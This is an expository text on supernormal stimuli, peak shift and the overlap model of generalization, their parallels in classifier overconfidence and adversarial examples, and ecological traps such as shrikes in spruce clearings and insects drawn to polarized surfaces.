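The shape of an egg affected whether a gull would sit on it, but most colours did not. Gulls sat equally readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs. But if an egg of normal size and shape was bright red, a gull would begin to sit down, stop, and peck hard at it, over and over, because the shape triggered sitting while the red triggered pecking. If the gull settled, it stayed, because it was then responding to the feel of the egg beneath it and the colour no longer had any effect.

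The same colour makes a chick beg and an adult attack. A stimulus is strong or weak only for a particular response at a particular moment, as Tinbergen insisted.

To count as supernormal, a dummy egg must draw a stronger response than the real one. A gull's willingness to sit on a blue wooden egg shows only that the gull is undiscriminating, since gulls and other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate many rounded objects of widely varying size and colour. Ross-Smith lists several birds in which later work found supernormal responses to eggs of particular sizes or colours, among them oystercatchers, greylag geese, pied flycatchers and herring gulls. For the gulls she cites Baerends and Drent's 1982 work.

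### Butterflies

Experiments on the grayling butterfly give the clearest account of how a crude dummy can work. A male grayling takes off after any female that flies past. In work published in 1942, Tinbergen and three colleagues tested males with paper butterflies. The males chased dark models more often than white ones, fluttering models more often than gliding ones, and near models more often than distant ones.

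These features could stand in for one another. If a white, gliding model drew few chases, the experimenters could improve it equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter. In what he was careful to call only an analogy, Tinbergen compared this to several taps filling one tank. The strength of the response depends on the water level, not on which tap the water came from. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call this pattern heterogeneous summation. Ross-Smith also found it in the rod, where the gains from stripes, redness, length and thinness added up to the whole effect.

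Summation helps explain why the rod is an effective stimulus even though it has no eye, head or yellow. A rule that required each of these would exclude the rod, but under a rule that only adds up a few features, a surplus of one can make up for the complete absence of others.

Male graylings also ignored colour when chasing females, although they could see it. They chased paper butterflies of every colour, and for a long time Tinbergen believed that the species was colour-blind. Then he tested males that were looking for flowers, and they strongly preferred yellow and blue. Better colour vision would not have made the males more selective in their chases, because their rule for chasing females did not use the colour information they already had.

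This explains how a poor copy can succeed, but a dummy of the silver-washed fritillary can do better than a real female. Males respond to the flashing pattern of a female's beating wings. According to Ross-Smith, Magnus reported in 1958 that flashes faster than normal stimulated the males more strongly.

In other cases, animals prefer a feature their own species lacks. Ross-Smith gives the example of the least auklet, a small seabird whose males have no crest. Females preferred males with crests like those of two related species. She also mentions a frog, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose females prefer mating calls with an extra sound at the end, though their own males never make it. The white stripes on the rod may be another such case, since no parent gull ever had them.

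### Strong responses without measured harm

The experimenters counted pecks, chases and attempts to sit, usually over a minute or less. Nobody measured whether a chick that preferred the rod ate less, grew more slowly or was more likely to die. A newly hatched lesser black-backed gull carries about four days' worth of yolk, so half a minute of pecking at a rod (a knitting needle, in the thickness tests) is unlikely to harm it.

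Ross-Smith suggests that a supernormal bill might do harm because chicks would use energy on excessive pecking and might be slow to turn from the bill to the food. This could be one reason why gulls never evolved white stripes. But she also found that an object held in the tips of the bill readily drew chicks' pecks away from the red spot. She did not test the idea with a striped bill, so it remains a reasonable guess.

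The cuckoo chick is the most commonly cited example of a harmful supernormal stimulus in nature. Its large, colourful gape and intense begging calls are supposed to be more stimulating than those of the host's own young, so that the host can't resist feeding it. The chick clearly harms the host, but it is less certain that a supernormal response is the cause, and Ross-Smith cites one study from 1999 against this explanation.

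To find out whether striped rods could harm gulls the way beer bottles harmed the jewel beetles, someone would have to leave rods beside the nests for a week or two and weigh the chicks.

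## Why a response can be strongest to something never met before

A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at a green light will also peck at lights of other colours, though usually less as the colour gets further from green. An animal's generalization gradient is the curve showing how strongly it responds as a stimulus departs from familiar ones. If the pigeon has learned about only one colour, the curve peaks at that colour.

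In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres (nm), but not for pecking at a light of another wavelength. In later tests the birds pecked most at a light that had never earned them food, on the far side of 550 nm from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Hanson used four unrewarded lights, and the closer the unrewarded light was to 550 nm, the further the peak shifted from 550 nm.

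The pigeons' preference seems to come from the way animals generalize. Ragworms may explain why gull chicks peck at a striped rod, but the pigeons' preference needs no such special history, since lit keys played no part in their evolution.

### One curve minus another

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and falls away on both sides in a bell curve. Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, with its own bell curve around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the first curve minus the second.

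A bell curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the tendency to respond barely drops just past the rewarded light, on the side away from the unrewarded one. The tendency to hold back is still falling there, so the difference between the two is largest slightly beyond the rewarded light. If both curves have the same height and a standard deviation of 10 nm, an unrewarded light 30 nm away shifts the peak by only 0.3 nm, one 20 nm away shifts it by 2 nm, and one 10 nm away shifts it by 5.4 nm. Hanson's pigeons also showed larger shifts when the unrewarded light was closer to the rewarded one.

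The explanation also implies that the effects of unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel out, leaving the peak where it was. *When time matters*, a conditioning study, used this arrangement and found no peak shift. It cites Ng and colleagues, who found the same result in people.

Other experiments tested for the tendency to hold back. The psychologist John Staddon describes one in a textbook. Pigeons earned food by pecking a blank key but not by pecking a key showing a vertical line. When the experimenters tilted the line, the birds pecked more the further it was from vertical. Staddon's explanation is that the unrewarded stimulus prompts other activities, such as pacing and turning, which leave less time for pecking.

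If the tendency to hold back has its own generalisation curve, the weakest response should also lie beyond the unrewarded stimulus, on the side away from the rewarded one. Hanson's birds pecked so little in that region that the effect was hard to see. In 1965 Norman Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nm, so that they pecked at all of them. He then trained them to tell 550 from 560 nm. After this training, they pecked least at a colour beyond the unrewarded one.

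Spence's theory fails when stimuli differ in intensity. In the theory, response strength is the difference between two bell curves, which returns to zero far from both centres. But animals trained with lights or sounds of different strengths often respond more and more as the stimulus moves past the rewarded one.

### The overlap model

In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), Ghirlanda and Enquist derived both kinds of curve from a single rule. They describe a stimulus as a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity it causes in each receptor cell of a sense organ on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap of two stimuli a and b is their scalar product, found by multiplying the two activities in each receptor and adding up the results.

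a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Let s+ be a stimulus the animal responds to strongly, through learning or inheritance, and s− one it responds to weakly. The model ranks any stimulus s by how much more it overlaps with s+ than with s−:

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

In a hypothetical eye with two receptors, s+ is (0.6, 0.4) and s− is (0.4, 0.4). s+ excites the first receptor more than s− does, and both excite the second equally. The stimulus in the last row of the table, which the animal has never met, excites the first receptor fully.

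| Stimulus | Activity | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | Score d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s− | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| s+ | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| New | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The new stimulus gets the highest score. This could not happen if the response depended only on similarity to s+, because nothing is more similar to s+ than s+ itself. *Intensity generalisation*, which compares several models, also concludes that similarity is hard to reconcile with the data on intensity.

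The result holds for any number of receptors. Every stimulus on the straight line through s− and s+ has the form

s(x) = s− + x(s+ − s−),

where x is 0 at s−, 1 at s+, and greater than 1 beyond s+. The score can also be written as d(s) = s·(s+ − s−). Putting s(x) into this gives

d(s(x)) = ‖s+ − s−‖²x + s−·(s+ − s−).

The last term is a constant. The factor multiplying x is the squared distance between the two training stimuli, which is positive whenever they differ, so the score keeps rising past s+ until some receptor reaches its limit. In the example, the squared distance is 0.04 and the constant is 0.08. The new stimulus lies at x = 3, so its score is again 0.20.

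These scores only rank the responses. The model predicts that the animal will respond more to the new stimulus than to s+, but scores of 0.20 and 0.12 don't mean that it will peck two-thirds more often.

### Testing the model on loudness and colour

Huff, Sherman and Cohn tested rats in 1975 with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding some rats at the quieter noise and others at the louder one. In both groups, the response rose in the direction from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one. Rats rewarded at the quieter noise therefore responded more to quieter sounds, which would not happen if animals simply found strong stimuli more exciting. The overlap model predicts the results in both groups, because exchanging s+ and s− reverses the direction in which the score grows.

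Experiments on inherited responses give similar results. The male graylings' preference for dark paper females rose steadily through the shades of grey, and herring gulls preferred the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably prefer a white one. Ringed plovers chose eggs with black speckles on white over their own brown-speckled eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the plover's s− is the sandy background of the nest, so an egg that contrasts more with the sand lies beyond s+. They call this provisional because the experimenters didn't test other patterns. If they are right, a plover should also prefer a plain sand-coloured egg to a dark egg with light speckles.

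For colour, the same formula gives a curve with a peak. Each light receptor responds best to one wavelength, so changing the wavelength makes some receptors more active and others less, while total activity stays about the same. The path through receptor space is therefore curved. With many evenly spaced receptors whose sensitivity follows a bell curve, the overlap between two lights is a bell curve in the difference between their wavelengths. The score is then one bell curve minus another, as Spence assumed.

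This also explains why some training produces no shift. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. Silence overlaps equally with every tone, so the birds had no reason to favour higher or lower tones. They responded most at about 1,000 hertz.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed data from psychology and ethology and found two shapes of response curve in animals from insects to humans. When the total amount of stimulation stays constant, the curve peaks near a familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When intensity changes, the curve often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. The patterns were largely the same for learned and inherited responses, and the review found no difference in principle between peak shift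 and supernormal stimulation. On this evidence, Tinbergen's distinction between learned and innate responses matters little for how they generalize to new stimuli, so it is more reasonable to compare an inherited response with one learned by an artificial system.

The effects can be small or complicated. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bumblebees visited a colour just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour itself, which is a weak form of peak shift. In people, responses often keep rising as the stimulus becomes more extreme, instead of reaching a shifted peak. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018), people notice a relation such as "the greener one is right" and apply it to every new case, and peak shift appears when something makes the rule harder to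 use.

Some results also contradict the simplest version of the model. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* (2013), rats trained with a black panel 50 cm long responded more strongly to one of 100 cm. The extra length lies beyond the area the training panel covered, so it adds no overlap. Tilted lines raise a related difficulty, which Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge. Lines at different angles overlap only where they cross, yet animals generalize smoothly from one angle to the next. A realistic model would have to apply the overlap rule to later stages of processing, where cells respond to angles or lengths, but biologists know much less about those stages than about receptors.

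### By-product or adaptation?

The overlap model describes how the bias could arise but doesn't explain why selection left it in place. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that if selection penalized errors on only one side of the normal stimulus, nothing restrained the response on the other side.

A hypothetical ground-nesting bird often finds pebbles smaller than its eggs but never finds anything egg-shaped that is larger. Birds that sit on pebbles waste their time, so selection favours a preference for larger objects. Being willing to sit on an egg twice the normal size does no harm, because there are no such eggs. When an experimenter puts an artificial egg of that size beside the nest, the bird chooses it.

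In the overlap model, the pebbles are an s− on one side of s+, and there is no s− on the other side. The learned equivalent of adding a penalty for oversized eggs is training with an unrewarded stimulus on each side of s+, and in experiments that did this, the peak did not move.

Staddon's argument explains why selection would not have removed a preference for giant eggs, but not why the preference exists. If the bird's ancestors never met such an egg, ignoring it would have done them no more harm than preferring it, so something else must make the response stronger to giant eggs.

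A response may keep growing beyond the range of familiar signals because a stronger signal is better evidence. In the earlier example of prey deciding whether to run, the ratio that measured the evidence for danger was e^(2x − 2), where x was the strength of the signal. It is about 7 for a typical predator signal of 2 and about 400 for a signal of 4, which the animal would hardly ever have met. An animal that responds most to the most extreme signal is therefore drawing the right conclusion. This assumes that safe and dangerous signals are equally variable. If the safe ones vary more, very extreme signals are more likely to be safe.

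The other possibility is that the rise is a by-product of how recognition works. Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tested this in 1993 with simulated females whose recognition system was a small neural network. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes how they used a procedure that mimicked natural selection to make the network respond strongly to long-tailed males and weakly to short-tailed ones. The resulting networks also had biased responses to certain other forms, and Enquist and Arak concluded that such biases are inevitable in any recognition system. The males' tails then grew longer over the generations, even when this threatened their survival.

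In later simulations by Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), signallers and receivers evolved together, and receiver biases again promoted costly, exaggerated signals. How exaggerated signals become in nature probably depends on the kind of bias. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference, unlike the open-ended preferences that intensity can produce.

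These simulations show that a bias can arise without having been useful, but they do not rule out Staddon's argument. Enquist and Arak's networks had to reject short tails but faced no penalty for accepting extra-long ones, which is the condition he described.

Such biases may not be fixed. Endler and Basolo (1998) point out that sensory systems vary between populations and continue to evolve. In *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* (2014), whether people saw an illusion of size depended on the kind of judgement they were making. If receivers can suppress an illusion when it would mislead them about a mate, selection should favour those that do.

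The by-product explanation seems to better explain why the response rises, since peak shift appears in pigeons trained on arbitrary colours and in very simple networks. Staddon's argument better explains why the rise lasts. *Generalization and Tinbergen's four whys* (Cheng, 2002) also treats functional and mechanistic explanations as complementary. Testing Staddon's argument for a particular species would require a record of its ancestors' errors, which biologists rarely have.

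### Classifiers far from their training data

A linear classifier is one of the simplest programs that learn to sort things into two classes. It multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a learned number called a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and b a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. The overlap model is a linear classifier with weights s+ − s−. Like any linear score, its score has no maximum, so it keeps rising past s+.

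Many programs convert the score into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of 10 becomes 99.995%. An input far beyond every training example, in the direction that raises the score, therefore gets a more confident answer than any of the examples did.

Many deep neural networks are approximately piecewise linear. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks almost always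 become highly confident there.

The remedies resemble adding an unrewarded stimulus on the side that had none. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on images far from the training data, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network, designed to score higher than every other class far from the data.

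Researchers can also search for the input that most excites part of a network. They start with an image, calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the activity of a chosen unit, adjust all the pixels to increase that activity, and repeat. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied this method to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity, to maximize the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. The optimized image produced a predicted response about four times that of a photograph of a face, which the paper calls a super-stimulus effect. That result comes from a model of the brain, but optimized images have also produced unusually strong responses in real neurons, in monkeys (Bashivan and colleagues, 2019) and in mice (Walker and colleagues, 2019).

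These images are the closest artificial counterpart of the striped rod. In both cases, people altered a stimulus until it produced a stronger response than normal, and the result need not look much like the natural object.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a program misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced these errors to the same linear score. If an attacker may change each input value by at most a small amount ε, they can raise the score the most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting it from every value with a negative weight. With n values and weights of average size m, the score rises by εmn.

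A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If each input changes by ε = 0.007 of the full range in the direction that raises the score, and the average size of the weights is 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. That is enough to take the confidence from under 1% to over 99%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed how an image-recognition network classified a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In one of their tests, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered images wrong.

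That explanation became widely accepted, but later work undermined it for deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed instead that the boundary between two classes can be tilted so that it passes very close to the data, where a short step crosses it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by calculating where the linear regions of trained networks begin and end. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, although the linear explanation implies that they should share one, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The argument that many small changes add up still holds exactly for linear classifiers, but it cannot be the whole explanation for deep networks.

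The comparison with supernormal stimuli is weaker here. An adversarial change can be imperceptible because it spreads over thousands of inputs and changes each one very little, but a supernormal stimulus is conspicuous. In the two-receptor example, one receptor went from 0.6 to 1.0, and people can easily see that a red rod with white bands is not a gull. Adversarial changes also have to match the weights closely, so finding them usually takes a deliberate search, whereas an animal can come across something unusually bright or large by accident.

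Either kind of exaggeration can occur while a cue still predicts what it used to predict. The pigeons' preference, for example, shifted while 550 nm still signalled food.

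## How environmental change turns a cue into a trap

An insect-eating bird chooses its nest site in spring, weeks before it has chicks to feed. It settles where the leaves are fresh and green, because green trees usually have plenty of insects later in the season. One year, foresters spray part of the wood with insecticide. The sprayed trees look as green as the others, so the bird is just as likely to nest there, and if it does, its chicks go hungry.

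Robertson and Hutto use a hypothetical bird that is attracted to green leaves to show how a trap forms. A cue predicts an outcome, the environment changes, the animal responds to the cue as before, and its fitness falls. The response persists because the bird's attraction to green leaves evolved in unsprayed forests.

A cue becomes a trap when the environment changes so that following it no longer benefits the organism on average. A false alarm in an unchanged environment is not a trap, because following the cue still helps overall.

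### Three routes into a trap

A habitat can become a trap because its cues become more attractive, because the habitat itself becomes worse, or because both happen together.

Suppose a bird chooses its habitat by shrub density, and a restoration programme plants shrubs in a place that is poor in other ways. If the new shrubs are as dense as those in a good habitat, the bird cannot tell the two places apart and settles in either. This is an equal-preference trap. If the shrubs are denser than in any natural habitat, they act as a supernormal stimulus and the bird prefers the poor place. Robertson and Hutto call this a severe trap and expect it to do more damage to a population, because it draws animals away from good habitat. Asphalt is a severe trap for mayflies, and a plantation of black locust, an exotic tree, may have been one for blackcaps, which are small European songbirds. The blackcaps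 settled in the plantation before they settled in natural floodplain forest, although predators destroyed more of their nests in the plantation. They probably preferred it because its shrubs came into leaf earlier or because it offered more food.

Insecticide makes a habitat worse for birds without changing its cues. In Robertson and Hutto's example, this produces only an equal-preference trap, because sprayed and unsprayed trees look alike. But if foresters sprayed all the greenest woods, birds would still prefer them to browner woods that now had more insects, so a fall in quality can also produce a severe trap.

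Chestnut-collared longspurs, North American grassland songbirds, seem to be in an equal-preference trap. They arrived at about the same time in native grassland and in stands of a non-native plant, so they apparently found both equally attractive. But in the non-native stands, predators took more of their nests and the nestlings grew more slowly.

The cue can also be the presence of other animals. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes juvenile reef fish that settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their own species were there. If adults stay after the coral dies, their presence no longer indicates living coral.

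A cue and a habitat can change together, as they did for indigo buntings. These songbirds prefer forest edges, which storms and other natural disturbances used to create in places with few predators. When researchers cut patches of forest, giving some much more edge than others, older males favoured those with more edge and were more likely to return to them the next year. Birds that nested near the edges raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted nest predators.

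### Traps, sinks and neglected habitats

Ecologists call a habitat a sink when deaths there outnumber births, so its population lasts only while animals keep arriving from elsewhere. Animals may live in a sink without preferring it. A young bird that finds every good territory occupied makes no mistake by breeding in a sink if it otherwise could not breed at all.

A trap need not be a sink either. Suppose a bird population grows by 2% a year in one wood and by 1% in another, but the birds prefer the second. The second wood is a trap, even though its population is growing. A habitat that is both a trap and a sink endangers a population most, because it draws in animals that could have bred successfully elsewhere.

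In *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues (2011) mention a borderline case, in which northern wheatears in Sweden do not distinguish between habitats where their population grows and habitats where it declines. Hollander and colleagues don't count this as a trap because the birds do not prefer the worse habitat, but it would be an equal-preference trap by Robertson and Hutto's definition.

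It can be hard to tell in advance whether a change will create a trap or cause the reverse error, in which animals avoid a good option. *When good animals make bad decisions* (Swearer and Hale, 2017) discusses *Undaria*, an exotic seaweed that is replacing native seaweeds in a bay near Melbourne. It might attract fish without giving them enough food or shelter, or it might be a good habitat that they avoid because it looks unfamiliar. Researchers sometimes found fish living in it but did not know how well the fish survived or bred there.

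### What counts as evidence

Like Robertson and Blumstein, Robertson and Hutto require measurements of both preference and fitness. Choice experiments that make every option equally available give the clearest evidence of preference. In the field, researchers can record the order in which migrants settle, since the first arrivals have the widest choice, and where dominant animals live, since they can take the places they want. Animals should also return more consistently to a habitat they prefer, and their numbers there should vary less from year to year, because the surplus animals settle in less attractive habitats when the population is large. Each of these signs could have another explanation, so Robertson and Hutto recommend using several.

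They applied their criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap or that other researchers had cited as evidence of one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Another 18 relied on population density instead. In five, researchers set out artificial nests and recorded predation on them, but no bird had chosen those sites, so the results could not reveal a preference. Only one of the 45 papers estimated both adult survival and breeding success.

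Five papers met all the criteria. Robertson and Hutto considered the evidence strong for mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies at oil spills and buntings at forest edges, but weak for blackcaps and longspurs because neither study had replicate plots of each habitat. Many of the 45 studies were not designed to test for traps, so the low count is weak evidence of how common traps are.

The later total of 100 species, from Robertson and Blumstein's 2019 search, includes evolutionary traps of every kind, so it does not directly update the earlier count. *Ecological traps* (2016), a systematic review, reports that most researchers had studied behaviour in a few neighbouring patches of habitat, while conservation managers need to know whether whole populations decline.

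Evidence of evolutionary traps in the sea came late. Swearer, Morris and colleagues reviewed the main causes of ocean change to explore why so few researchers had looked for marine traps. One of the first documented cases was the southern hulafish, a small Australian reef fish. According to Swearer and Hale, it was three times as likely to settle on artificial reefs as on natural ones, and nine times as likely to die on the artificial ones.

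Many altered habitats are not traps. The meta-analysis *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 646 measurements of preference and fitness from 38 papers on 29 species, mostly birds, in and around cities. Many of the species preferred the more urban habitats and did at least as well there as elsewhere. The results varied widely, partly because researchers had measured preference and fitness in different ways. The sample also probably overrepresents species that cope well with cities.

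### Shrikes in spruce plantations

The red-backed shrike is an insect-eating songbird that winters in southern Africa. In southern Belgium it breeds on farmland with bushes, and in recent decades it has also moved into clearings where foresters have felled blocks of spruce. In one of the more thorough field tests, Hollander and colleagues followed shrikes at 118 sites across both habitats from 2008 to 2010.

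On average, males settled in the clearings more than three days earlier than on farmland. Males in the clearings also had wings about 1.5 mm longer and somewhat larger black eye masks. Wing length increases with age in shrikes, and both features may indicate dominance. The birds therefore preferred the clearings by two of Robertson and Hutto's measures.

They bred better on farmland. Among first clutches, the proportion that produced at least one fledgling was about 14% higher there. Farmland broods had about half a nestling more on average, and the nestlings were in better condition, judged by weight, wing length and leg length. Pairs that lost their first clutch could lay another, and these replacement clutches succeeded about equally often in both habitats. But replacement broods had almost one nestling fewer, so pairs that lost their first clutch tended to raise fewer young.

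These figures may understate how poor the clearings are, because older males and early arrivals usually breed more successfully and should have raised breeding success there.

Hollander and colleagues did not measure how many adults or young survived to the next year, which is the main gap in the evidence. They argue that nestlings in good condition generally survive better, so higher survival among the woodland young is unlikely to make up for the smaller broods. Adult survival is still unknown. The clearings may be a trap without being a sink, because it is also unknown whether their shrike population would shrink without new arrivals.

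Hollander and colleagues also did not identify the cue that attracts the shrikes. The clearings may look like the gaps left by storms and fires, where shrikes may have nested before farming spread across Europe. Nests may fail more often in the clearings because predators hunt along the surrounding forest edges, or because young spruces hide a nest less well than thorn bushes do. It is therefore unclear which of the three routes led to this trap.

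### A trap in the Price equation

A trap affects both the size of a population and the preferences of its members. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, used the Price equation to follow the two together:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if animal i chooses the preferred habitat and 0 if it chooses the other, so the average, z̄, is the share of animals choosing the preferred habitat. Δz̄ is the change in that share from one generation to the next. The animal's fitness, wᵢ, is the number of offspring it contributes to the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness. If w̄ is below 1, the population shrinks.

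The covariance, Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ), measures the effect of selection. It is positive if animals that choose the preferred habitat have more offspring than the others, and negative if they have fewer. When z can only be 0 or 1, the covariance is

z̄(1 − z̄) × (fitness in the preferred habitat − fitness in the other).

The last term, E(wᵢ Δzᵢ), measures how much offspring's choices differ, on average, from their parents' choices. Δzᵢ is the average choice of an animal's offspring minus the animal's own choice. E is the average over all parents, and wᵢ gives more weight to parents with more offspring. If offspring always choose as their parents did, this term is zero.

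Suppose inheritance is perfect and 80% of the animals choose the preferred habitat. Fitness is 1.07 there and 1.02 in the other habitat. Then the preferred habitat deteriorates and fitness there drops to 0.80.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness, w̄ | 1.06 | 0.844 |
| Covariance | 0.16 × 0.05 = +0.008 | 0.16 × (−0.22) = −0.035 |
| Change in share, Δz̄ | +0.8 percentage points | −4.2 percentage points |
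| Share in the next generation | 80.8% | 75.8% |

Selection immediately acts against the old preference, but the population shrinks by about 16% in that generation. If the other habitat has room for everyone and nothing else changes, fewer than half the animals choose the trap after six generations. The population keeps shrinking until the sixteenth generation, when it is about 30% of its original size, and then starts to grow.

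Fletcher and colleagues treat a large negative covariance as the sign of a strong trap. This can mislead when nearly all the animals make the same choice, because selection then has hardly any variation to act on. If 99% chose the preferred habitat in the example, the covariance would be only −0.002, although the population would shrink by almost 20% in a generation.

The last term matters because animals cannot always live where their parents did. Suppose the preferred habitat is still good but nearly full, so 5% of the offspring born there have to settle elsewhere. The covariance is still +0.008, but the last term is 0.8 × 1.07 × (−0.05) = −0.043. The share choosing the preferred habitat falls to 76.7%, about the same drop as the trap caused. Counting the animals in each habitat would not show whether crowding or selection caused the drop, but the equation puts the two effects in separate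 terms.

### Two simulated traps

Fletcher and colleagues then simulated populations of migratory birds. Each landscape began with room for 1,000 territories, some in high-quality habitat and the rest in moderate habitat. Each year, 60% of adults and 30% of young birds survived. In high-quality habitat the birds produced an average of 1.57 young, so their numbers there changed by a factor of 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.57 = 1.07 a year. In moderate habitat the factor was 1.02, and in the low-quality habitat that formed the traps it was 0.83.

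For 20 years the birds preferred the high-quality habitat and did well there. Fletcher and colleagues then introduced one of two traps. In a degradation trap, the high-quality habitat became low-quality but stayed as attractive as before. In a novel habitat trap, land the birds had never used became low-quality habitat that resembled the high-quality kind. The amount and quality of the trap habitat were the same in both cases.

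After another 100 years, each population had either gone extinct, persisted while still preferring the low-quality habitat, or escaped, meaning it survived and no longer preferred that habitat on average.

Over 37,500 simulations of each trap, degrading a good habitat caused extinction more often than adding a bad one. When birds follow the old cue into a degraded habitat, their numbers fall by 17% a year. When a bad habitat is added, some birds following the same cue still reach the good habitat, where their numbers grow by 7% a year. If the birds settle equally in both, their total falls by 5% a year. After ten years, 500 birds following the cue would fall to about 78 in the first case and 299 in the second.

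Much of the difference arises because a degradation trap removes the best habitat, while a novel habitat trap leaves it in place. Fletcher and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with milder degradation, so that the landscape's average quality was the same for both traps. Degradation was still worse, but by much less. The F value, which indicates how strongly a factor affects the outcome, fell from 2,883 to 195 for the type of trap and rose from 3,670 to 4,846 for the strength of the birds' original preference. So in a real landscape, how much good habitat is left and how strongly animals prefer the bad habitat may matter more than how the trap arose.

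The accuracy of inheritance also had a large effect, because imperfect inheritance supplies the variation in preference that selection needs.

*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modelled a network of local populations connected by migration. Traps did the most harm when they made up a large share of the habitat, reduced fitness severely and were highly attractive. More surprisingly, species with high intrinsic fitness were the most susceptible.

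A shrinking population can also lose the protection that crowding gives it. In Fletcher and colleagues' model, the probability that a bird settles in the habitat it prefers is

Ag / [Ag + (1 − A)(1 − g)],

where A is the share of the available land that is of the preferred kind, and g is the probability that the bird would choose it if both kinds were equally available. Take a bird with g = 0.9 whose preferred habitat is now the trap. In a crowded landscape where only a tenth of the free land is trap habitat, the bird settles there half the time, and otherwise ends up in the better habitat that it likes less. Once numbers have fallen and half the free land is trap habitat, it settles there nine times out of ten.

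## Insects at polarized surfaces, turtles and moths at lamps

Biologists can change how a surface reflects light or switch off a lamp far more easily than they can alter a wood to find out which of its features attracts a bird. Experiments with light have therefore come closer to identifying the exact cue behind a trap. In some, researchers also tracked the animals' paths, which helps show what the animals were doing when they went wrong.

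### Why polarized light meant water

Light is a vibrating electric field. In direct sunlight the field vibrates in all directions at right angles to the light's path, while in polarized light it vibrates mostly in one. Sunlight falling on a pond behaves like an equal mixture of two parts, one vibrating horizontally and the other, called "vertical" for short, vibrating in the upright plane that contains the ray.

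A smooth surface reflects more of the horizontal part, and at one angle it reflects nothing else. The reason is that light makes electrons in the water vibrate, and a vibrating electron gives off no light along its own line of vibration. For the vertical part, that line coincides with the path of the reflected ray when the reflected ray is at right angles to the ray entering the water. This happens at the Brewster angle θ, measured from the vertical:

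tan θ = n

Here n is the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. For water it is 1.33, which makes θ about 53°.

The degree of polarization, d, compares the horizontal light H reaching an eye with the vertical light V:

d = (H − V)/(H + V)

Suppose 100 units each of horizontally and vertically polarized light fall on a pond at the Brewster angle. The surface reflects 7.7 units of the horizontal light and none of the vertical, so the reflected light alone would have a degree of polarization, d, of 100%. But some light enters the water, scatters off the bottom and comes back out. If a pale bottom sends up 5 units of each, all 5 vertical units and 4.6 of the horizontal ones pass through the surface. The light leaving the pond then has an H of 12.3 and a V of 5, and d falls to 42%. With a dark bottom that sends up only 1 unit of each, d is 79%.

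Ponds and rivers polarize roughly 30% to 80% of the light they reflect (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018, *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*). Before people built roads and windows, little else on land did so. All known insects that need fresh water to survive or breed can see polarized light. Polarization is also a steadier sign of water than brightness around sunset, when many of these insects fly. Many adults have only a few days to mate and lay eggs, so they can learn little from a mistake.

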